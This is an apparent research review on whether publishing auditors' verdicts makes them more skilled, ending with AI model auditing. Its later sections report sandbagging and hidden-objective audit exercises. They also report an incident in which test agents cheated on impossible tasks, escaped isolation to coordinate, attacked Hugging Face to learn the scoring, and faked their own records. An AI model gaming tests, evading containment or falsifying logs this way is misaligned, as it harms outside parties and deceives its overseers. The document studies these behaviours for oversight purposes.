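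Managers chose an average effort of 7.0 in the half of the groups where firms saw only the sum of ability and effort, and 4.2 in the half where firms saw ability separately. In theory, effort should have been zero when firms saw ability, and managers did choose zero 40% of the time, compared with 17% when ability was hidden. The firms also behaved much as Holmstrom supposed. An extra point of effort raised their offers by about as much as an extra point of ability when they couldn't separate the two, but didn't raise their offers when they could.

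The result supports the prediction of Dewatripont and colleagues that information about fixed talent weakens the motive to work.

An earlier experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka, with a similar design, had found the opposite. Average effort was 3.6 when ability was hidden and 5.5 when ability and effort were both visible. Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to gratitude. In the earlier experiment, firms paid a wage before managers chose their effort, and the effort benefited the firm, so managers could return a generous wage by working harder. An auditor with a long relationship with one regulator may be closer to that setting, while one that wins new clients on its record is closer to the experiment in Bonn and London.

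Neither experiment is about learning. Effort lasted for one result and, unlike study, left the manager no more able in the next round.

### Warnings that excuse the auditor

Other experiments study what readers learn from an audit report. In 2016 the American audit regulator was proposing that reports describe "critical audit matters", the parts of an audit that required especially difficult or subjective judgement. Researchers at the University of Texas showed attorneys, financial analysts and investors mock reports with and without a description of these matters, according to UT Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016).

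*The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty* (Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues, 2020) reports that critical audit matter disclosures served as a warning to readers, who had less confidence before any error came to light and held the auditor less responsible once one did. Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016) found that, under certain conditions, jurors were also less inclined to hold an auditor liable for missing a fraud, because the disclosure made the fraud seem more foreseeable. Other experiments have found that such disclosures increase the blame, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the case and the wording.

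Where disclosure does reduce blame, it should also reduce the auditor's motive to learn. In the earlier example with invented auditors, suppose readers assume that in a flagged area the skilled ones are right only 70% of the time and the others 60%. The gap in reputation between a right and a wrong verdict then falls from 0.40 to 0.11, so training that raises accuracy by five points adds 0.0055 to expected reputation per checked verdict instead of 0.02. The smaller gap is fair if the area really is that hard. But an auditor who flags everything would get the same protection without deserving it, much like the auditor in Chen and colleagues' model who admits to an imprecise audit.

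These experiments measured readers' reactions and did not test how hard auditors chose to work. The drop in auditors' motive to work hard is inferred from the drop in blame.

### What carries over to AI auditors

The Gujarat trial has the great advantage of studying real auditors whose income was at stake, but its back-checks were unusually easy to do. Sampling waste water from the same outlet ten days later, with the same method, fairly tests the original reading. An AI auditor's work can be checked in the same way only when a second team can run the same tests on the same version of the model. That would catch an auditor who invented or botched results. It would be less useful for checking a search for unknown weaknesses, because a second team can expose a miss by finding something but proves very little if it finds nothing.

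AI auditors also differ in their access to information. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed American audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outside auditors of AI have struggled to get. The back-checkers in Gujarat also had plenty of relevant experience and could never compete for the same plants. In a field of a few dozen organisations, it will be hard to find a checker who is as skilled as the auditor and not a rival. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a period longer than the two years they studied.

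The laboratory evidence is most useful for understanding how readers judge experts. The Zurich observers rated a member's ability 34 to 48 points higher after a right decision than after a wrong one, at least roughly the gap that Bayes' rule implies. They rated members too highly overall, and gave some credit even to those whose mistakes had proved that their ability was low.

But those observers learned the true colour of the jar after every round, and earned money for judging well. In Koch and colleagues' experiment, firms lost money on 77% of the managers they hired in the first six rounds because they mistook effort for ability. In the last six rounds, they lost money on 36%. They needed that sort of feedback to improve, and people who rely on AI audits rarely get it.

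The laboratory experiments described here offer only indirect evidence on whether visibility makes experts learn more. Fehrler and Hughes assigned ability by computer, and Koch and colleagues drew it at random. The experimenters varied who would see the advice, but participants could not buy better information, as the agent in Bar-Isaac's model can.

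## Evidence from financial auditing, credit ratings and factory inspection

Professional auditors spend years learning the work, which no laboratory experiment can reproduce. Governments have several times changed, from a fixed date, what the public sees of financial auditors' work. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment if they can find similar audits that it did not affect. These studies rarely observe skill directly, and most infer it from the client's accounts, fees or inspectors' findings on the auditor's files.

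### Naming the partner who led the audit

For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, Britain's Companies Act required the partner who led an audit to sign the report in their own name. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts from the year before the rule and the year after it, using American and other European companies as control groups. Audit quality and fees were generally higher after the rule.

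One of their measures was discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting judgements and that a statistical model can't explain. Large values suggest that managers adjusted the figures and the auditor let them. Relative to the control group, these accruals fell by 0.041 in Britain. That is nearly half a standard deviation in a later American sample, and a large effect for a signature. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, which may not have affected British accounts in the same way as the others. When the Netherlands introduced a similar rule, Blay and colleagues found no substantial change in quality, as Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *What’s in a Name?*

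The American rule was weaker. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered making partners sign audit reports, but audit firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits. Since 31 January 2017, firms have instead named the partner on a separate document, Form AP, which appears on the regulator's website up to 35 days after the audit report.

Cunningham and colleagues first compared companies with themselves a year earlier, using about 2,200 to 3,200 companies depending on the measure. Discretionary accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts had fallen, while fees had risen. To test whether the rule caused these changes, they used control groups of companies for which it changed nothing. One was large companies that had already named their audit partner in online records of shareholder meetings. Another was companies whose audit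 reports came out just before the rule began.

Compared with these groups, eight of nine measures of quality showed no statistically significant effect. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their profits sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partner, but not relative to the other group. The estimates are precise enough to make an effect as large as the British one unlikely, since the largest fall in discretionary accruals within the margin of error was 0.019. The estimates cover only the first year, which is their main weakness.

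Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported a significant rise in audit quality in 2017. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, the study compared companies only with their own past, so its estimate would also include the effects of anything else that changed that year.

Naming audit partners may have made little difference because, as audit firms had argued, partners already felt accountable. Another possible reason, from models of career concerns, is that a name is useful to readers only when they can link it to a later check of the partner's work. Companies that correct misstated accounts do so on average 786 days after the misstated period began, so in the first year hardly anyone could know which of the newly named partners had been wrong. An experiment by Lambert and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests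 that names may matter more as records build up. Investors in the experiment were less willing to put money into a company whose audit partner had another client that had corrected its accounts.

Auditors often keep their careers even after an official finding against them by name. Thomson Reuters describes research on 465 auditors whom American regulators had punished for misconduct. Between 40% and 73% of them left their firms, compared with 95% of corporate managers in the same position. Most paid no fine, but most faced suspensions from auditing listed companies. The researchers concluded that firms thought many of these auditors were valuable enough to outweigh the damage to the firm's reputation.

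### Publishing what inspectors found

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. The public part lists audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the client. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays secret for 12 months, and the PCAOB may publish it only if the firm has failed to deal with it by then, so publication is a penalty for failing to improve. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* says that publication is a judgement on what the firm did in those 12 months, not a comparison with other firms.

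In October 2011 Deloitte became the first of the four largest audit firms to receive this penalty. According to Treasury & Risk (2011), the criticisms came from a 2007 inspection, and one was that the firm's culture tolerated poor audit approaches. Readers were therefore learning how the firm had worked four years earlier. Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte* reports that inspectors had found problems in 27 of 61 audits, where staff relied too heavily on what the client's managers told them. Deloitte disputed the conclusions and said that it had invested in all the areas named.

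Better measurements exist for an earlier rebuke, a disciplinary order against Deloitte in December 2007. *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs* (2015) compares Deloitte with the other three large firms over the next three years. Deloitte became less able to keep clients and attract new ones, and its fees grew more slowly. But there was little or no sign that its audit quality differed from its rivals' before or after the order. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2019), in *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms*, found little or no change in quality after two later censures of large firms.

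These results support only part of the argument for publication. Deloitte lost business because of the public rebuke, as models of reputation predict, but the loss didn't measurably improve its audits. The evidence is limited because it concerns one firm during a financial crisis, and the usual measures of quality may be too crude to show differences between four large firms.

Smaller audit firms sometimes respond to published criticism by giving up their registration. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) studies 158 published sets of quality-control criticisms between 2004 and 2012 and finds that the number of criticisms affected whether a small firm did this. If the weakest firms leave, average skill rises even if no auditor improves.

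### Did criticised firms learn?

The most encouraging evidence comes from small audit firms. *PCAOB Inspections and Audit Fees* (Offermanns, 2011, preliminary draft) followed 139 first-time inspections and compared firms whose reports listed failings with firms whose reports were clean. The criticised firms raised their fees more, especially where they had faced strong competition or where clients had shown little interest in quality, which suggests that pressure on fees had led them to cut corners. They also hired more professionals and specialised more in particular industries, mainly through the new clients they took on.

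Of the changes in these records, specialising comes closest to gaining expertise, because an auditor who sees many banks learns how banks go wrong. But regulators don't criticise firms at random, and higher fees or more staff may mean only that auditors worked more hours. Offermanns cites a study by Lennox that found no rise in criticised firms' average fees after inspection.

Publishing inspection reports may make auditors work harder on the particular task that inspectors criticised. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* finds that critical reports led auditors to examine clients' internal controls more rigorously, and that fees rose. This is an improvement, but auditors can make it by responding to the inspectors' criticism, without getting better at finding problems that inspectors haven't thought of.

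Extra hours can also be a sign that an audit firm is badly run. Aobdia, in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, used the regulator's unpublished data on large firms and found that those with more organisational faults, such as poor leadership or methods, spent more hours on each audit but did worse work for the same fees. A study that measured quality by hours would have ranked these firms above better-run ones.

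Auditors also prepare for the check itself. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that partners at the largest firms could predict when their own firm would inspect them and which audit it would choose. Their teams put extra effort into that audit and returned to their usual level after a favourable result. The extra effort had no visible effect on the quality of clients' accounts. Auditors in the Gujarat trial couldn't prepare this way because they didn't know which readings would be repeated.

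The accounting firm KPMG used confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, in what became known as the "steal the exam" scandal. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) notes that KPMG withheld the names of the partners involved, so investors couldn't tell them apart from partners who were leaving their clients in the normal rotation.

After two decades of published inspections, training at the largest firms was still a concern. The PCAOB's *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024) describes how the regulator interviewed 156 leaders and partners at six firms to find out why deficiencies had been rising since 2020. According to CFO Brew (2024), people at all six firms said that a lack of staff had contributed to the failings or worried them. The PCAOB study also found that the "apprenticeship culture", in which juniors learn by working beside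 experienced auditors, had weakened, and suggested remote work as one reason. Partners have an interest in blaming staff shortages, but the finding fits the other evidence. Publishing failings gives a firm much more reason to correct files this year than to train the people who will lead audits in ten years.

### When the inspector changes

Since then the published scores have improved. In the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 26% of the audits examined at the four largest firms lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. That share fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

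The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's own body, treats the improvement in inspection results as meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical. It puts the probability that the latest drop was due to chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to 14% or 17%. Meanwhile, the government had replaced almost all of the regulator's board and cut its budget and staff. Unlike the year before, the regulator published no study explaining the improvement. The four reports had all carried the same date a year earlier, but their dates were now spread over nine weeks. This spread could mean that firms had persuaded the board to remove findings.

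Firms may challenge a draft report in private, so outsiders can't tell whether a published score reflects more skilled auditors or a more lenient inspector. A lenient inspector passes nearly everyone, so passing is weak evidence of skill. Auditors then have less incentive to become more skilled, even though someone still checks and publishes every result.

### Losing a whole firm

In 2004 Kanebo, a large Japanese cosmetics company, revealed a huge accounting fraud. Its auditor was ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms and the local affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Prosecutors indicted three of the firm's auditors, who admitted taking part. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator ordered the firm to suspend its audit work for two months from July. PwC split the firm into Aarata, a small firm for which it promised higher standards, and Misuzu, a larger one. After irregularities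 came to light in another client's accounts in December 2006, PwC decided to close Misuzu.

Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, counted the listed companies that the firm and its two successors audited:

| Financial year | What had happened | Listed clients |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Kanebo had revealed the fraud | 471 |
| 2005 | Prosecutors had indicted three auditors | 469 |
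| 2006 | The regulator had suspended the firm | 362 |
| 2007 | Misuzu was closing | 75 |

Clients in Japan could hardly ever sue an auditor, so they had little reason to value one for the compensation it could pay. The departure of ChuoAoyama's clients in 2006 is therefore good evidence that they cared about its reputation. They were 23 percentage points more likely to change auditor that year, compared with other firms' clients and other years and not counting moves to Aarata. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were the most likely to leave. None of the clients that moved to rival firms had the same signing partner before and after the move, so they were not following their old partners. The clients' share prices barely reacted to the scandal.

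The main weakness of this evidence is that the suspension itself made clients look for another auditor. Companies were supposed to have an auditor at all times, and a client that had already found a temporary one could stay with it cheaply. Skinner and Srinivasan read 40 of the notices companies issued when they changed auditors, and the companies that gave a reason cited the suspension. Clients also learned more about the auditors' honesty than about their skill, since the auditors had known about the fraud.

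The table doesn't look like the gradual revision of belief in Holmstrom's model. Chuo, the larger of the two firms that merged into ChuoAoyama, had been responsible for three earlier audit failures. Despite that record and the arrests and indictments over the Kanebo fraud, ChuoAoyama lost a net two clients in the two years up to its suspension. It lost more than a hundred when the regulator suspended it, and most of the rest when it closed. Clients may have doubted the firm much earlier but thought switching auditors wasn't worth the trouble until an official decision showed that others doubted it too.

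The American firm Arthur Andersen had a similar history. Skinner and Srinivasan recount that it paid $27 million, $110 million and $217 million to settle cases over three failed audits, including those of Waste Management and Sunbeam. It had begun to lose some clients in 2000, before the problems at Enron, the energy company it audited, came to light. But Barton, whom they cite, found that 95% of the companies that changed from Andersen did so after prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. By then a client had to leave whether or not it thought its own audit was good. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but the firm had long since stopped auditing, so it could not repair its reputation with later correct verdicts, as a working firm can.

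Closing a firm also punishes people for their colleagues' mistakes. ChuoAoyama began with 347 partners, and all of them lost their firm over the conduct of a few. Individual partners evidently kept some of their reputation. After Misuzu closed, the share of its former clients that kept at least one of their previous signing partners ranged from 27% to 54% across the new firms.

The threat of closure may also give auditors little reason to learn. For the invented auditor with a reputation of 0.5, training that produces five more correct verdicts per hundred is worth $60,000 per audit if 30% of verdicts are later checked. Suppose instead that nobody checks routine verdicts, but one wrong verdict in a thousand causes a scandal that destroys the auditor. Training then lowers the chance of ruin by 1 in 20,000 per audit, which is worth $250 because the auditor's reputation is worth $5 million.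 The threat of closure deters fraud, which the auditor can choose to avoid, better than it rewards small improvements in skill.

PwC responded to the scandal by sending senior auditors from Britain and the United States early in 2006 to improve operations and training at ChuoAoyama. But PwC's chief executive later said that Aarata was small because only that many staff met the firm's standards. So PwC relied largely on selecting able people, since training the rest would have taken too long. The effect on rivals may not have lasted. Murase, Numata and Takeda report in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that sensitivity to reputation decreased after the collapse, perhaps because clients had one fewer large firm to choose from.

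### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies have nearly ideal conditions for building a reputation, because they publish every rating and defaults later provide a check on them. But a bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that adding a competitor made ratings worse.

Standard & Poor's and Moody's dominated credit ratings for a long time before a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch gained more market share with those where it gained less. Where Fitch gained more, the two older agencies gave more favourable ratings, and those ratings followed bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. The main weakness of the comparison is that Fitch's growth was not random, so the industries where it grew more may have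 differed in other ways. The result fits the view that a reputation is worth protecting only if it brings future profits, which competition reduces.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives* (2011) models analysts who start at a rating agency and may later move to a bank. The agency has less reason to train analysts who may leave. But the chance of a better job also gives analysts a reason to become good, so a higher chance of moving can either raise or lower accuracy. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (2013), they find that an agency is more likely to issue inaccurate ratings when its fees are high, when it has to compete hard for analysts and when defaults are rare. In a boom, training costs more and mistakes are less likely to be exposed.

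AI auditors seem to face similar conditions now. Demand for their work is growing, AI developers can hire away their best people, and few of their verdicts are checked later. But this evidence comes from models in which rating agencies can give a favourable rating to a client that pays for it, and a donor-funded evaluator has less reason to do that.

### Factory inspectors

Western brands pay private auditors to visit their suppliers' factories and look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits. They had no change in publication rules to study, so they compared teams with different training and experience, allowing for differences between the factories.

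Teams with less training or experience reported fewer violations. So did teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before, all-male teams, and teams paid by the factory. The last result agrees with the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more truthfully once a central fund paid them.

The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody knows how many violations there really were, and audit firms may have sent their best people to the worst factories. If the pattern does reflect skill, an untrained team's report on a bad factory looks like a trained team's report on a good one, which makes it hard to base an auditor's reputation on findings. A factory that can choose its auditor might prefer the untrained team, so publishing how many violations each auditor finds could send work to the least skilled auditors.

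### The central bank transcripts

Most of these records don't show whether auditors worked harder or became more cautious, because they contain only the final verdict. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, also left a record of its discussions. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes and kept transcripts, but most members didn't know this. In late 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the transcripts, including those of past meetings, after a five-year delay.

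Prat, whose model predicts conformism when verdicts are visible, studied the change with Hansen and McMahon in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They used software that sorts speech into topics to compare what members said before and after they learned that the public would read it. New members have the most reputation still to build, so publication should have affected them more than it affected experienced members, who served as the control group.

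Both predicted effects appeared. In the first part of each meeting, on the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and referred more to data, which suggests they had prepared more. In the policy debate that followed, they interrupted less and kept closer to the subjects the chairman raised. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much a member's choice of topics carried over into what others said later. Newer members became more influential after publication, which suggests that the gain from preparation was the larger effect.

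This measure tracks influence rather than accuracy, and well-prepared members could persuade a committee of something false. The committee also began announcing its interest rate decisions in February 1994, so more than one thing changed at about the same time. However, comparing newer members with longer-serving ones removes anything that affected both groups equally.

If the result carries over to audits, publishing a team's reasoning after a delay would make junior auditors study the case more thoroughly and speak up less when a senior colleague disagrees. The central bankers' gain came from reading more before each meeting. The Zurich students had no way to prepare, and their committees missed more flaws under full observation.

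### How these records compare with the models and with AI

The evidence is consistent with Holmstrom's model, in which people work harder when others will judge them by the result. Criticised firms hired staff, and newer committee members prepared more. There is much less evidence that this effort made people more expert. When auditors knew in advance which part of their work would be examined, they mostly improved that part, which resembles Bar-Isaac's argument that visibility draws people towards particular tasks. The models do not account for how unevenly reputations change, since clients stayed through several bad signals and then left at about the same time.

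AI auditors have less stable standards than accountants do. An inspector can compare an accountant's file with written rules that change slowly. If an AI evaluator chose the best test available in the spring, and models could recognise it by the autumn, a critic would have trouble showing that the choice was a mistake. The dispute over the 2025 inspection results arose even though accountants' standards are much more settled.

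Having few auditors also makes it harder to punish any one of them. When the Japanese regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, the other large firms could not take on all its clients at once. The professional body discouraged rivals from poaching them, and 99 companies went without an auditor for two months and then returned to ChuoAoyama. A government that depended on two or three teams able to test the most powerful models would find it even harder to suspend one, and the teams would know this.

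Observed failures are rare in AI auditing, so it would be hard to measure whether publication makes auditors more accurate. Suppose publication raised their accuracy from 75% to 80%, which would be a worthwhile gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical confidence, a researcher would need about 1,100 checked verdicts from before the change and 1,100 from after. Financial auditing has thousands of listed companies and a regulator that inspects audit files, yet researchers still disagree about whether naming the partner responsible for each audit improved audit quality.

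## How skilled AI auditors are and how their mistakes come to light

One way to measure auditors' accuracy without waiting for an incident is to hide a flaw in an AI model, give the model to auditors who don't know about the flaw, and mark their answers.

### Exercises with a known answer

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise that staff of Britain's AI Security Institute ran with outside colleagues. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for instance by deliberately giving wrong answers. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models these were.

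In 160 person-hours, the testers classified one of five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, but weren't told how they had done so far. This time they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two models correctly, one fewer than if they had labelled all five honest.

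The testers had prepared most of their methods in advance, so the score probably reflects the difficulty of the task more than their skill. The test was also harsh because the first team was trying to fool them and gave the honest models odd habits to attract suspicion, which is closer to auditing a dishonest developer than an ordinary one. In a practice round with simpler models, the testers did much better in 40 hours, though they still missed one sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate accuracy.

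In another 2025 exercise, teams searched a model for a hidden objective its makers had planted. A team that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only send the model questions did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. One correct guess counted as success. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which uses a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised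 this to 58%.

Better tools often failed to help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up good evidence when tested separately but made little difference to the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise or didn't draw the right conclusion. If human auditors have the same trouble, better tools are a poor substitute for learning to interpret the results. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models would probably do better.

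The agent also found different flaws with different tools. Petri is a program in which one AI model questions another and a third grades the conversation. When the agent could read Petri's results, it identified a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Two competent auditors can therefore miss different flaws, and a single miss is weak evidence that an auditor lacks skill.

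A set of planted flaws gives better evidence of an auditor's skill than one checked verdict. If the invented auditors are right either 90% or 60% of the time, a client should raise the probability that an auditor is skilled from 0.5 to 0.73 when it classifies at least four of five models correctly, and lower it to 0.11 when it gets three or fewer right. One checked verdict would move the probability only to 0.6 or 0.2. But both exercises compared methods, not audit organisations, so clients can't use the scores to choose an auditor.

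### Evaluators who test the same model

Researchers can also compare evaluators with each other, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

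Many of these differences probably come from choices about how to run and score the test rather than from mistakes. In one cybersecurity test, a model has to name the group behind an attack. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an example in which the same 50 answers score 44% if only exact matches count and 70% if the name of a related group earns credit. The makers of the test didn't specify which rule to use. Scores also depend on how much computation the tester lets the model use for each answer, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

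AI auditors are sensitive to small changes too. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to score how much AI coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, from 1 to 10. Giving the auditing model a real software project to draw on lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target. For another pairing, giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and a short description of that test produced most of the effect. A company could therefore look honest or dishonest depending on how an auditor set up Petri. The three models that graded the conversations agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

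An evaluator can also be consistent without being accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge that scored the same work twice gave the same answer 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the test's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Rechecking the judge's work with the same method would have confirmed almost all of its errors.

Human experts disagree even more in some fields. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers to questions about mental health. Real differences between the answers accounted for only about 27% of the variation in their ratings. The experts disagreed partly because they had different views on what an AI system should do. Training can't settle that disagreement, so a regulator would have to choose a standard before anyone could call one expert's verdict a mistake.

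### What access, data and computing power add

In a study published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor's resources matter, using small neural networks called probes in place of auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals a probe could see, how many questions it could ask and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times. The detection scores below range from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

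| Audit task | Systems audited | Effect of more questions | Effect of seeing more of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a system treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer who passes off the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Helps up to about 100 questions per system | Score rises from 0.5 to about 0.7 |
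| Detect a language model's lies | Four large language models | Score rises by 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them | Score rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer, little after that |

An outsider with enough data can therefore do the first kind of audit almost as well as an insider, but has no realistic chance of doing the second. An audit for lies that used 100 examples and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one that used 3,000 examples without internals. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over data and internal access, with a company that refuses deep access offering more data instead.

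Probes trained to detect one kind of lie scored 0.99 on new examples of it. On other kinds of lie they scored 0.67 on average, and in some cases no better than chance. Training on more examples usually made their scores on other kinds slightly worse. An auditor who published only the first figure would look far more expert than they were, and a client would find out only when a model lied in an unfamiliar way. These results can't show whether a human auditor would notice that the kind of lie had changed.

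### Where skilled auditors come from

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that several surveys of the field, including *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), found that auditors had no shared standards, tools or legal protection. Some of that has changed. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from 2025, sets minimum conditions for access, resources and freedom of analysis. Tools such as Petri are available, and government institutes test models together. Legal protection has improved less. In 2024 researchers were still calling for a guarantee that people who probe models wouldn't lose their access or face legal threats.

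People develop testing skill largely through practice, and few organisations get much practice. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by ten government institutes, and in each one the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data in the early exercises to writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ever ran a model. If people learn to draw out a model's abilities by doing it, the joint tests probably added most to the skills of institutes that were already the most expert.

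Outside expertise is greater on harms that anyone can study using public models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from model developers with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. The outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. Developers don't always use this work. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on openly released models included any third-party evaluation.

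Much of this talent is in universities, which Brundage and colleagues see as an obvious source of auditors. Auditors compete for these specialists with AI developers, who can usually outbid a non-profit, though the size of the pay gap is hard to document. The prospect of a job at a developer may encourage people to learn auditing, much as it may for credit analysts who hope to move to a bank. It also gives auditors a reason to avoid offending a future employer.

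### Independence and knowledge gained inside a company

Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs freedom to judge and publish, the means to run and repeat tests, and the ability to continue from one model to the next. Working inside an AI company gives evaluators the means to test but can threaten their freedom. In October 2026 METR wrote that outside evaluators should ideally have access to code and equipment comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones. The next month OpenAI announced assessments by four outside groups, and Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI could approve team members and choose which staff they spoke to.

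Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off between independence and access depends on the audit. Outsiders can measure unequal treatment without giving up any independence, but to detect manipulated answers, auditors need to see inside the model, so they need the company's cooperation.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented example. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test in which AI agents had to break into software through a specified weakness. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

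*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which planned a two-day visit and then invited them back twice.

| Visit | Agents' records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions |
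| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The main kinds of message and how cooperation developed, with a warning that most of the activity was probably missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The order of events, who wrote most messages, and that some agents had faked entries in their own records |

The investigators were equally skilled on all three visits, so their conclusions improved mainly because they had more data and time. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, readers would have seen a much weaker report and might have blamed its authors.

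Wijk and colleagues took no payment, as is METR's policy, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting it and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The disclosure is unusually direct evidence that wanting to be invited back can affect what auditors publish, even when they earn no fee.

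### Relying on AI agents for the analysis

Many of the 1,300 records were millions of words long, so the investigators had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators didn't notice either error for some time. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reported.

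Wijk and colleagues name three risks. The auditing agents probably made other errors that nobody caught. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records they were reading, so their summaries may have been too charitable. One summary didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The auditing agents may also have lied, since GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign of this but weren't confident they would have detected it.

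They believed that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that no one could have done the work by hand in the time available. The most important skill was therefore checking the work of unreliable assistants. Outsiders can hardly judge this skill from a finished report unless its authors describe the errors they caught.

### How a verdict comes to be judged

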